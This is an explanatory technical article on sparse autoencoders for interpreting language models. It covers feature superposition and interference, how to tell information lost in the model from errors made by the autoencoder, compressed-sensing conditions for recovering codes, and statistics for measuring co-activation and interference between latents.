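# Feature interference in sparse autoencoders and how to tell it from information loss

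## How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation, and where a concept can go missing

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states, or activations, of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept a person could name. But the directions overlap, so one concept can disturb the reading of another, which is called interference. A concept can also be missing from the reading, either because the network had already dropped the information or because the autoencoder failed to pick it up. The reading alone is not enough to tell which happened.

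### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents each token as a vector x of d numbers, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, autoencoders often read the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The sum starts with the token's initial embedding (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each activation belongs to one layer and one position, so a concept can be present in the vector for "shovel" at layer 10 and absent from the one at layer 20.

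A feature, in the sense used here, is a concept or variable that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. The idea that features are directions in the space of activations goes back to word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, add an argument from how networks work. Most of the computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a fixed direction. On this picture an activation is a weighted sum,

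x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on most tokens. Not everything fits. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, among them features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical lower bound on this overlap to features. For N directions of unit length, the squared inner products summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions come to at least N(N − d)/d. For five features in a plane, the minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon reaches. Elhage and colleagues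 trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

This arrangement is called superposition. A network can use it because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, which keeps individual overlaps small, and because rarely active features seldom activate together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers first suspected it because some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without superposition.

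The price shows up as soon as anyone tries to read a feature back. Taking the inner product of the activation with the unit direction w_i gives

w_i · x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

The first term is the strength of the feature. The sum is interference, which every other active feature contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with w_i. A reader can remove that sum only under certain conditions, which the next section covers.

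### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. The code has m entries, with m usually much larger than d. Each entry belongs to one latent, which has a row of W that detects and a column of D that writes. The columns of D together form the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Training in this original form minimises

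‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code, and it penalizes using many latents. Counting the active latents would measure this more directly, but the count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it.

Later variants differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay on. ReLU, the original rule, keeps every positive encoder score and sets the rest to zero, but the penalty used with it also shrinks the remaining values below their true size. JumpReLU, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each activation. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao,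 Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. A separate section covers how TopK selection affects interference. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the limit across a whole batch, so one token can use a single latent and another more than eighty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation on its own. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts.

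Two numbers accompany almost every published autoencoder:

L0 = average number of non-zero entries in z

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the mean activation. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an autoencoder that always outputs the mean. A good score on both numbers does not make a dictionary right. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case: an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per activation could reconstruct perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, and it would reveal no structure at all.

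Many papers use "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the autoencoder learned. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, distinguish the two by calling the learned unit a "latent". Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary before training. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are ever active. Shi and colleagues note that neither number is a count of features.

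### Four reasons for a silent latent

Suppose a latent is active on the word "shovel" in "This is a shovel." but drops to zero on the same word in "This is a yellow shovel." The second sentence still mentions a shovel, so the concept has gone missing somewhere between the text and the latent.

Latents that are active on a noun often stop firing when adjectives are added before it. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences by placing up to five adjectives before a noun, then compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60% of the original latents stopped firing, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Each of these latents could have stopped firing for any of four reasons.

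The information may be gone from the activation, which is a loss in the model. At this layer and position, the vector might be the same for a yellow shovel as for a yellow rake, and then no method of reading it can recover the difference. Shi and colleagues give a small geometric example in which three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the activation's inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the two negative ones, so the reading is exact. If all three are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. Even if the concept is lost from one vector, the model may still hold it at another token, since attention moves information between positions.

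In the second case, the activation distinguishes shovel from rake, but the autoencoder loses this distinction in its reconstruction. The dictionary may be too small to include a direction for shovels, or the few latents allowed for this token may all represent larger components. The shovel part of x then ends up in the difference x − x̂.

The third possibility, basis failure, is that the dictionary divides the space into different features than the model does. For example, it might contain a single latent for "yellow shovel", which is active while the shovel latent stays off. Nothing is missing from the reconstruction, because the direction of the combined latent includes the shovel direction. The sparsity objective encourages this because it penalizes one active latent for a combination less than two for its parts. Bussmann and colleagues found a related case in a small model trained on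 children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. Someone who relied on the general latent would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

Finally, the dictionary may hold the right direction while the encoder fails to activate its latent. Suppose that the directions for "yellow" and "shovel" have an inner product of −0.6, and that the encoder detects shovels along the true shovel direction with a threshold of 0.5. A shovel of strength 1 scores 1 alone, but only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when yellow is also present at strength 1, so the latent stays inactive. This encoder error comes from cross-talk, meaning interference on the encoder side, but poor training can also cause it.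 In a toy experiment by Bal (2026) that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 features each had a matching dictionary direction, with a cosine above 0.90. Yet 2 of the 22 latents never activated when their feature was present, even in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 failed this way in a deliberately degraded one.

The categories overlap. Basis failure and encoder error are causes, and either can result in loss in the autoencoder. For example, a dictionary with no direction near "shovel" has the wrong basis and also leaves the shovel out of its output. All four cases look the same in the code, where the entry for the shovel latent is zero.

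To find out why the latents were zero, Bolik and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers. At middle layers, roughly 60% of the silenced latents had been active earlier in the network. About 80% of these had encoder scores close to zero at the noun, whereas strong suppression would have given clearly negative scores. This is better evidence about the encoder than about the model, because a score near zero could come from loss in the model or from cross-talk that happened to cancel a feature that was still there. Absorption, the takeover seen with "Lily", does not seem to be the main explanation either, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to counter it, showed broadly the same pattern.

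### What reconstruction error leaves out

Even when the reconstruction error is very low, a concept absent from the autoencoder's code may still be present in the model.

Reconstruction error compares the autoencoder's output with the activation, so it does not measure what the model lost before that activation formed. For example, when the three features in a plane are equally active, the activation is zero. An autoencoder that outputs zero then has no error, even though all three features have been lost. Low error is therefore compatible with total loss in the model. It is also compatible with basis failure, where the output contains the concept but a different latent represents it.

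| Where the concept goes missing | Is it in the activation x? | Is it in the reconstruction x̂? | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the model | No | No | None |
| Loss in the autoencoder | Yes | No | Rises by the size of the missing part |
| Basis failure | Yes | Often, inside other latents' directions | Can be none |
| Encoder error | Yes | Partly or not at all, unless other latents make up for it | Usually rises |

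Even where the error does rise, an average such as FVU may barely change. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 10,000 and contributes a part of the activation worth a tenth of the average variance. An autoencoder that drops the concept entirely adds about 0.00001 to its FVU. That increase is too small to notice, even though rare but important concepts are the ones of most interest.

A dictionary with a lower FVU can have less reliable latents. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, that measured absorption for concepts of the form "this word starts with S". The absorption score is roughly the share of cases that the concept's main latent misses and other latents cover. At equal sparsity, the Matryoshka design cut this score from 0.49 to 0.05 but left two percentage points more of the variance unexplained.

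These distinctions matter to anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a specific feature among the things a good decomposition would allow, and a natural use is to watch the latent for a concept such as deception and feel reassured when it stays at zero. If the model lost the information, that reassurance is justified for that layer and position. A better autoencoder would not help, but checking another layer or token might. In the other three cases, the activation still contains the information and later layers can use it, so it is wrong to conclude from the zero that the concept is absent. The fix also depends on the cause. A larger dictionary or a higher L0 may recover what the reconstruction left out, but extra latents can make absorption worse, as the thousand-latent dictionary did with "Lily". An encoder error calls for a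 better way of computing the code, without changing the dictionary.

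## When overlapping features can still be told apart

Overlap between two features interferes with a simple reading of either one, but it does not necessarily destroy information. Examples with two or three directions in a plane can show encoder error, basis failure and information loss in the model, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

### Two directions that overlap

Suppose a network has just two features, with unit directions

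d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Their inner product is 0.6. When both are active at strength 1, the activation is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Projecting x onto either direction gives 1.6. The true strength is 1, and the extra 0.6 is interference from the other feature.

Both strengths can still be recovered from the activation. Writing it as x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ gives two equations in two unknowns, and least squares, which picks the strengths with the smallest squared reconstruction error, returns exactly 1 and 1. Repeated correction also works. It starts with 1.6 for the first feature and subtracts that feature's share from the second reading, which leaves 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.64. Subtracting the second feature's share from the first reading then gives 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.64 = 1.216. The next estimates are 0.870 for the second feature and 1.078 for the first, and both sequences approach 1.

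An encoder that skips this correction passes the raw scores to the decoder. The output is then 1.6d₁ + 1.6d₂ = 1.6x, which overshoots x by 0.6x, a relative squared error of 0.36. This error comes entirely from the encoder, because the dictionary is correct and the activation has lost no information.

Better encoder directions would also solve the problem. The vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) is at right angles to d₂, and b₂ = (0, 1.25) is at right angles to d₁. Both have an inner product of 1 with x. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. The accuracy of a linear reading depends on how much each probe direction overlaps with the other features' directions, and the features themselves may overlap heavily. In one of the paper's constructions, all the feature directions are nearly parallel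 and the linear readings still work, although this needs long vectors and becomes impossible when all vectors have length close to 1. Such probes are more sensitive to noise. Here b₁ and b₂ have length 1.25, so they amplify noise by a factor of 1.25. At an overlap of 0.95, the factor would be 3.2.

A dictionary with a single latent along (2, 1) would reconstruct the activation (1.6, 0.8) perfectly, because the activation lies on that line. The latent's value would be about 1.79, which also gives a lower sparsity penalty, 1.79 against 2. But the network has no feature along (2, 1), so this is basis failure with zero reconstruction error. The correct dictionary with a crude encoder had an error of 0.36, so ranking the two by reconstruction would put the wrong dictionary first.

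### Three directions that cancel

The three directions from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, overlap less than d₁ and d₂ do, since each pair has an inner product of −0.5. But they cancel when equally active, so adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the activation. For example, strengths of (2, 1, 1) give the same activation as (1, 0, 0). The activation preserves only the differences between the strengths. The rest is lost in the model itself, so no decoder or dictionary can recover it.

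The same three directions may lose no information on one set of texts and a lot on another, depending on which combinations of features occur. Suppose that strengths are never negative and that at most two features are active at once. Each activation then has exactly one possible code. If the first two features have strength 1, projection followed by a ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. A better encoder can return (1, 1, 0). If strengths can be negative, the same activation could also come from the third feature alone at −1, so the code is no longer unique.

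### Conditions for a unique code

With thousands of directions, nobody can check every combination by hand. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives general conditions under which overlapping features can be told apart.

If two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same activation under a dictionary D, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ can have up to 2k non-zero entries, because the two codes may use entirely different latents. For every k-sparse code to produce a different activation, D must not map any non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. In the triangle, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation because their difference is (1, 1, 1), which D maps to zero.

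The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is zero. Codes with k non-zeros are unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. The triangle has a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for a single active feature. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so no overcomplete dictionary can guarantee unique codes once k exceeds d/2.

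This test shows whether activations keep the features distinguishable when it is applied to the network's own feature directions, but when applied to a learned dictionary it shows only whether the code is unique. For example, adding the merged latent along (2, 1) to a dictionary that already contains d₁ and d₂ gives x two exact codes, one using d₁ and d₂ and the other using the merged latent. This makes the code ambiguous without changing the activation.

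Spark is usually intractable to compute, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out. Mutual coherence is much easier. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* defines it as the largest absolute cosine between any two columns:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |dᵢ · dⱼ| / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

If at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, the interference on any projection is at most kμ. The code is guaranteed to be unique if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. However, the Welch bound limits how low coherence can go: for N directions in d dimensions, μ is at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.0156. With 100 active features, kμ is then at least 1.56, which exceeds the maximum signal strength of 1, and the uniqueness guarantee covers at most 32 active features. Recovery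 may still work well beyond that limit, but coherence alone can't guarantee it. Good spacing doesn't ensure recovery for larger k either, since the triangle's directions reach the Welch bound exactly and still cancel.

The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of columns. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zeros. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, and so the distances between them. For d₁ and d₂, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 but produces an activation with a squared length of only 0.8. That is a factor of 0.4, so δ₂ = 0.6.

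Any δ₂ₖ below 1 rules out collisions between k-sparse codes. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a stronger result by Emmanuel Candès: if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, an optimization method recovers the code with only a small error when the noise is small. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since least squares solves the two-direction example, which fails it. For unit directions, δ₂ equals the coherence and δ₂ₖ is at least as large, so a single pair of features with a cosine above 0.41 voids the guarantee for the whole dictionary.

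### Finding the code and finding the dictionary

Everything so far assumes that the directions are known. An autoencoder has to learn them, and that is a separate problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show why reconstruction can't settle it. For any invertible matrix M,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so a different dictionary with different codes produces exactly the same activations. Something else has to single out one of them, and the usual choice is sparsity. Classical results do guarantee recovery of the dictionary, but only if the data are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of features.

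The two-direction example shows why the variety matters. If the features always occur together at equal strength, every activation lies along (2, 1), and no amount of such data can show that there are two features. The merged latent then describes the data as well as any alternative. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, some activations lie along (1, 0) and others along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions can be identified. In practice, learning the dictionary may be harder than encoding activations with it. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, giving a trained autoencoder's dictionary a better encoder did little to improve recovery.

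### One linear map or a search

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues separate linear representation from linear accessibility. An activation can represent features linearly, as a weighted sum of their directions, even if no fixed linear map can read the features' strengths back from it.

A linear probe can score poorly on a concept that can be recovered almost perfectly from the activation. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that the activation is f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present independently with probability p, and has strength 1 when present. The best linear probe explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers f₁, and applying it to the negative of the activation recovers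 f₂, except when both features are present. This explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01.

The same gap appears with many features. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied independent, symmetric features passing through d hidden dimensions. With a linear decoder, superposition does no better, in order of magnitude, than storing d features at right angles and dropping the rest. With a cubic activation function and very rare features, the variance explained grows as d³ instead of d.

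Garg and colleagues prove that a layer's width must grow almost as k² if one linear map is to read every combination of k active features out of N, each to within an error ε. For the upper bound, they choose random directions that all overlap by less than ε/k, so the interference from k features adds up to less than ε. This takes a width of order k² log N / ε². For the lower bound, they show that in a much narrower layer, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are then so many such pairs that at least 2k features each interfere with the same probe by more than ε/k. The interference from at least k of these has the same sign, so activating those k together pushes the error above ε. Adding a bias and an activation function after the linear map does not significantly change the result.

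A nonlinear method can search for a code separately for each activation. Basis pursuit, for example, picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce x exactly. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it needs a width of only about k log(N/k).

According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovering a million concepts with 100 active at once requires about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

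These figures are rough because they come from formulas that hold only up to an unknown constant, which is set to 1 here. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery began at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here, still well below the 4,096 available. The 20,000 figure is less reliable because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for errors above k^(3/2)√5/√N, which is about 2.24 in this example. A feature that runs from −1 to 1 can't sensibly have an error larger than 2, so the 20,000 figure illustrates the trend but does not prove that 4,096 dimensions are too few.

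The k² result also covers the worst possible combination of features. Vompa considers a given set of active features with randomly chosen directions. Positive and negative overlaps then mostly cancel, and leaving noise aside, a width of

(2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

is enough to keep every reading within ε with probability 1 − δ. This grows with k instead of k², but the constants still matter. For the same million concepts, with ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. At a width of 4,096 it covers 26 active features.

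By a rough calculation, 100 active features produce interference with a standard deviation of about √(100/4096) = 0.16 on each reading. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and about 0.07% of inactive features cross it by chance. A probe for one named concept would be wrong on fewer than one token in a thousand, but among a million features the same rate gives around 700 false alarms alongside 100 true detections. Reading one concept is therefore much easier than writing out a full code, and success at reading one concept is little evidence that the full code can be recovered.

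A standard autoencoder is on the linear side of this divide, because its encoder computes each latent from one projection of the activation followed by a fixed rule. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) study features that are either present or absent, with noise added to the activation. They prove that no single projection can give the exact probability that a feature is present if its direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it. The evidence for d₂ should count for less when d₁ already accounts for it, by an amount that varies with the activation. Statisticians call this explaining away, and the step-by-step correction from 1.6 towards 1 is a simple version of it. The proof doesn't cover TopK encoders, because whether a latent stays on depends on all the other scores.

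### When interference helps

Most of these results treat interference as noise, which is reasonable if features are rare and unrelated. But words and concepts are related to one another, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can improve a reading.

A small case shows how. Let two features almost always occur together at the same strength f, and store both in one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. Projecting the activation onto either direction gives f/2 from the feature itself and f/2 from the other. The total is exactly right, and half of it is interference. Prieto and colleagues derive the general rule for a linear autoencoder whose d dimensions can hold all the variation in the features. With strengths measured from their averages, the interference on feature i is

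(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

so it is proportional to the signal it adds to.

To test this on realistic correlations, they built a dataset from Wikipedia text. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and autoencoders compressed these lists into far fewer dimensions. Every word was a known feature, so they could see where each word's direction lay. Related words formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle with "Christmas" near "December", so the reading for "Christmas" rose when "December" was present.

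The penalty matters because the two strategies need different amounts of weight. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires directions of about unit length, so the sum of squared weights is roughly the number of features, N. Sharing directions among correlated features can reduce that sum to the number of dimensions, d. A model can also use both strategies, with correlation making much of the interference useful and a ReLU with a negative bias removing some of the rest.

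Information is lost when features occur in unusual combinations. In the one-dimensional case, if either feature occurs alone at strength 1, both read 0.5, and the activation doesn't show which one occurred. This loss is in the model, but it barely affects the average error because it happens so rarely. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the usual co-occurrence of "Christmas" and "December" doesn't help. A large overlap between two latents that are often active together may therefore be a defect or a useful arrangement, and the size of effective interference (overlap multiplied by co-activation) doesn't distinguish the two.

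### Where real activations may differ

The theorems assume that features add linearly, lie along single directions and are sparse. Shi and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries also assume that each feature belongs to one layer. Language models break at least some of these assumptions, since some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions. A dictionary of single directions needs many overlapping latents to cover a curve, and these latents then activate together because of the shape of one variable, not because separate features interfere.

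The guarantees for random directions are also hard to apply to real language models, where Prieto and colleagues point to clusters of related features. Any close pair in a cluster is likely to exceed the 0.41 limit. Exceeding it removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the model has lost information, since d₁ and d₂ also exceed it and can still be told apart. Overlap does reduce the tolerance for noise. The closer two directions are, the smaller the difference between having one feature active and having the other, and a modest amount of unmodelled activity can hide that difference.

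Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how many are active at once, or what their directions are, and the calculation for a million concepts depends on all three. If only 20 concepts were active at a time, Vompa's formula would put the requirement at about 3,100 dimensions, and a single linear map would be enough for a typical set of them in a 4,096-dimensional model with random directions. With several hundred active, 4,096 dimensions would start to be too few even for the nonlinear methods.

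## Measuring co-activation and interference in trained dictionaries

Researchers measure interference between the latents of a trained autoencoder because they can't list the language model's own features. Running the autoencoder over text shows which latents are active on each token and how strongly, and the decoder gives the angles between their directions. Two latents interfere only if their directions are not orthogonal and they are active on the same token. Most of the common statistics measure only one of these conditions.

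### Counting joint firings

The simplest statistic is a joint count. Over n tokens, let N_i and N_j be the numbers of tokens on which latents i and j are active, respectively, and let N_ij be the number on which both are active. The pair's co-activation frequency is N_ij/n.

A frequency means little without a chance level. If every token activates exactly k of p latents, it activates k(k − 1) ordered pairs out of a possible p(p − 1). The average pair is then co-active on a share of tokens equal to

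k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1))

For k = 40 and p = 16,384, this average is about 5.8 in a million. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that all latents are equally likely to be active, and counts only latents that are ever active. The average holds without that assumption, because a code with k active latents always contains the same number of pairs. A dictionary whose latents fire in fixed groups has the same average as one whose latents combine at random, and the two differ only in how evenly co-activation is spread over pairs.

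The formula is a fair comparison for a single pair only if both latents have typical firing rates. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 10% of tokens fire together on 1% of tokens, about 1,700 times as often as the average pair.

Measuring counts this small also takes a lot of text, because many pairs that seem never to fire together just do so rarely. The average pair fires together about 12 times in two million tokens, and a pair of rare latents may not do so at all. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how often pairs fired together, taking one latent from each of two adjacent layers. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in a sample of two million tokens, but only 86% did in a sample of ten million.

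Co-activation measurements also depend on how close together two latents must fire to count. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counted two latents of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder as co-occurring if both exceeded a value of 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. This works well for finding latents that share a topic, and it found a large group that fires on code and mathematics. But two latents can both be active in every block of a mathematics paper without ever being active on the same token, in which case neither can interfere with the other's activation.

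Several measures turn the counts into a score. Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is:

N_ij / (N_i + N_j − N_ij)

Jaccard overlap runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on firing rates. Two unrelated latents score 0.18 if each is active on 30% of tokens, but only 0.005 if each is active on 1%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Jaccard overlap to match latents across dictionaries, and counts a latent as new if no latent in a reference dictionary reaches an overlap of 0.1 with it. It found that 68% of the latents in one ordinary dictionary were new relative to another that differed only in its random seed. Part of such a figure reflects how rarely the latents fire, since small random sets of tokens seldom overlap by 0.1.

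The phi coefficient corrects for firing rates. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n N_ij − N_i N_j) / √(N_i (n − N_i) N_j (n − N_j))

The phi coefficient is about 0 for unrelated latents, whether they are rare or common. Li and colleagues compared it with four other measures, including Jaccard overlap. They grouped latents using each measure and checked the groups against the decoder directions. Groups based on phi matched best. Latents that activate in the same passages therefore tend to have similar decoder directions, at least on a coarse scale.

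Levinson (2026, *MetaSAEs*) measured phi on single tokens for a dictionary of 20,480 latents trained on GPT-2 large. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, whether a latent stays on depends on the other tokens in the batch, so Levinson first gave each latent a fixed threshold to make the counts reproducible. Over 35 million tokens and about 209 million pairs, the average absolute phi was 0.00227. If latents were unrelated and tokens independent, sampling noise alone would give an average of at most 1/√n for n tokens, or about 0.00017. Co-activation is therefore clearly not random, but the typical pair is very close to independent.

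Averages over so many near-zero pairs are also hard to compare reliably. Levinson trained a second dictionary with a penalty on decoder directions that a small set of shared parts could reproduce. Its average was about 0.00210, 7.5% lower than the baseline's. But four more baselines trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, and the reduction relative to those is only about 2%.

Phi can also miss relationships between latents when firing rates are low or unequal. Suppose a latent for a rare concept is active on 0.1% of tokens, always together with a general latent that is active on 10%. Their phi is only 0.095. The overlap coefficient, which divides N_ij by the smaller of the two activation counts, is 1, showing that the rare latent's activations are nested within the general latent's. Two latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens but never on the same token have a phi of −0.001,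 which is hard to tell from chance. Absorption produces such pairs, for example the latent for "Lily" and the latent for female names, which stays off whenever the "Lily" latent is on.

### The matrix of code products

Co-activation counts treat a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, but a matrix of code products takes activation values into account. If Z has one row for each token and one column for each latent, then entry (i, j) of ZᵀZ is the sum of z_i z_j over all tokens. This sum is zero if the two latents are never active on the same token, and it grows with both the number of tokens on which they are active together and their values on those tokens.

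The crudest summary of this matrix is the share of its entries that are not zero. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of vision models, and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) both define a score called connectivity as one minus that share. They interpret a high score as a wide range of feature combinations, but under this formula it means that few pairs of features co-activate, so published values need checking before anyone compares them. Connectivity also has the sample-size problem, because a single co-activation makes an entry non-zero.

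Effective rank summarises the whole co-activation pattern in one number. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, normalised to sum to 1. Two equally active latents that never fire together have an effective rank of 2. If they always fire together at the same value, the effective rank is 1, because a single number would describe both. If each fires on half of the other's active tokens, it is about 1.75.

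*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computed effective rank for vision models at different sparsity levels. In standard autoencoders, the rank soon stopped growing as more latents were allowed per activation, which suggests that the encoder kept reusing similar groups of latents. The rank grew steadily in an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, a method that repeatedly picks the latent best aligned with the unexplained part of the activation and subtracts its contribution.

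Large values can distort the result, though. If two latents never activate together but one has values ten times as large as the other's, their effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.06. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* avoids this by scaling every column of Z to the same length first.

These statistics don't involve the decoder, so they don't measure interference. Two latents with orthogonal decoder directions can fire together on every token without affecting each other's readings.

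### What the angle between two latents misses

Decoder cosine similarity has the opposite limitation. It measures how much the decoder directions of two latents overlap, and for unit-length directions it equals the inner product d_i · d_j. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions in the dictionary. Both measures depend only on the decoder, so they would be the same even if the latents never activated on the same input.

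Some of the most extreme cosines in real dictionaries come from pairs of latents that seem to be active at different times. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of those active on more than 30% had a partner pointing in almost the opposite direction, with a cosine below −0.9 in both the encoder and the decoder. This is probably because latent values cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to cover both directions along one line. In several such pairs in Gemma 2 2B, the active latent often switched when the topic of the text changed. Ranking pairs by absolute cosine would put these at the top, but they do not interfere as long as only one of the two latents is active.

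Standard sparse autoencoders can space their directions well overall and still often activate overlapping ones together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measured overlap with the Babel function, which gives the largest sum of absolute cosines between one latent and r others, for a chosen r. It applied this both to whole dictionaries and to the subsets of latents that were active together. Standard autoencoders had less overlap than matching-pursuit ones across the whole dictionary, but more among the latents active on the same input.

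Pushing decoder directions apart does not reliably make latents fire more independently. The strongest setting of Levinson's penalty separated the directions the most, but it also raised average absolute phi by about 3% and made reconstruction clearly worse.

### Effective interference

Combining overlap with co-activation takes one step of algebra. Leaving out the fixed offset b, the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of components z_i d_i. With unit decoder directions, its squared length is

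‖x̂‖² = Σ_i z_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (d_i · d_j) z_i z_j

The first sum is what the latents would contribute if they were all at right angles. The second consists of cross terms, one for each ordered pair of active latents. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference of a pair as its cross term averaged over all tokens:

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) E[z_i z_j]

The average product covers how often the two latents meet and how strongly, and the measure separates these into

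I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij

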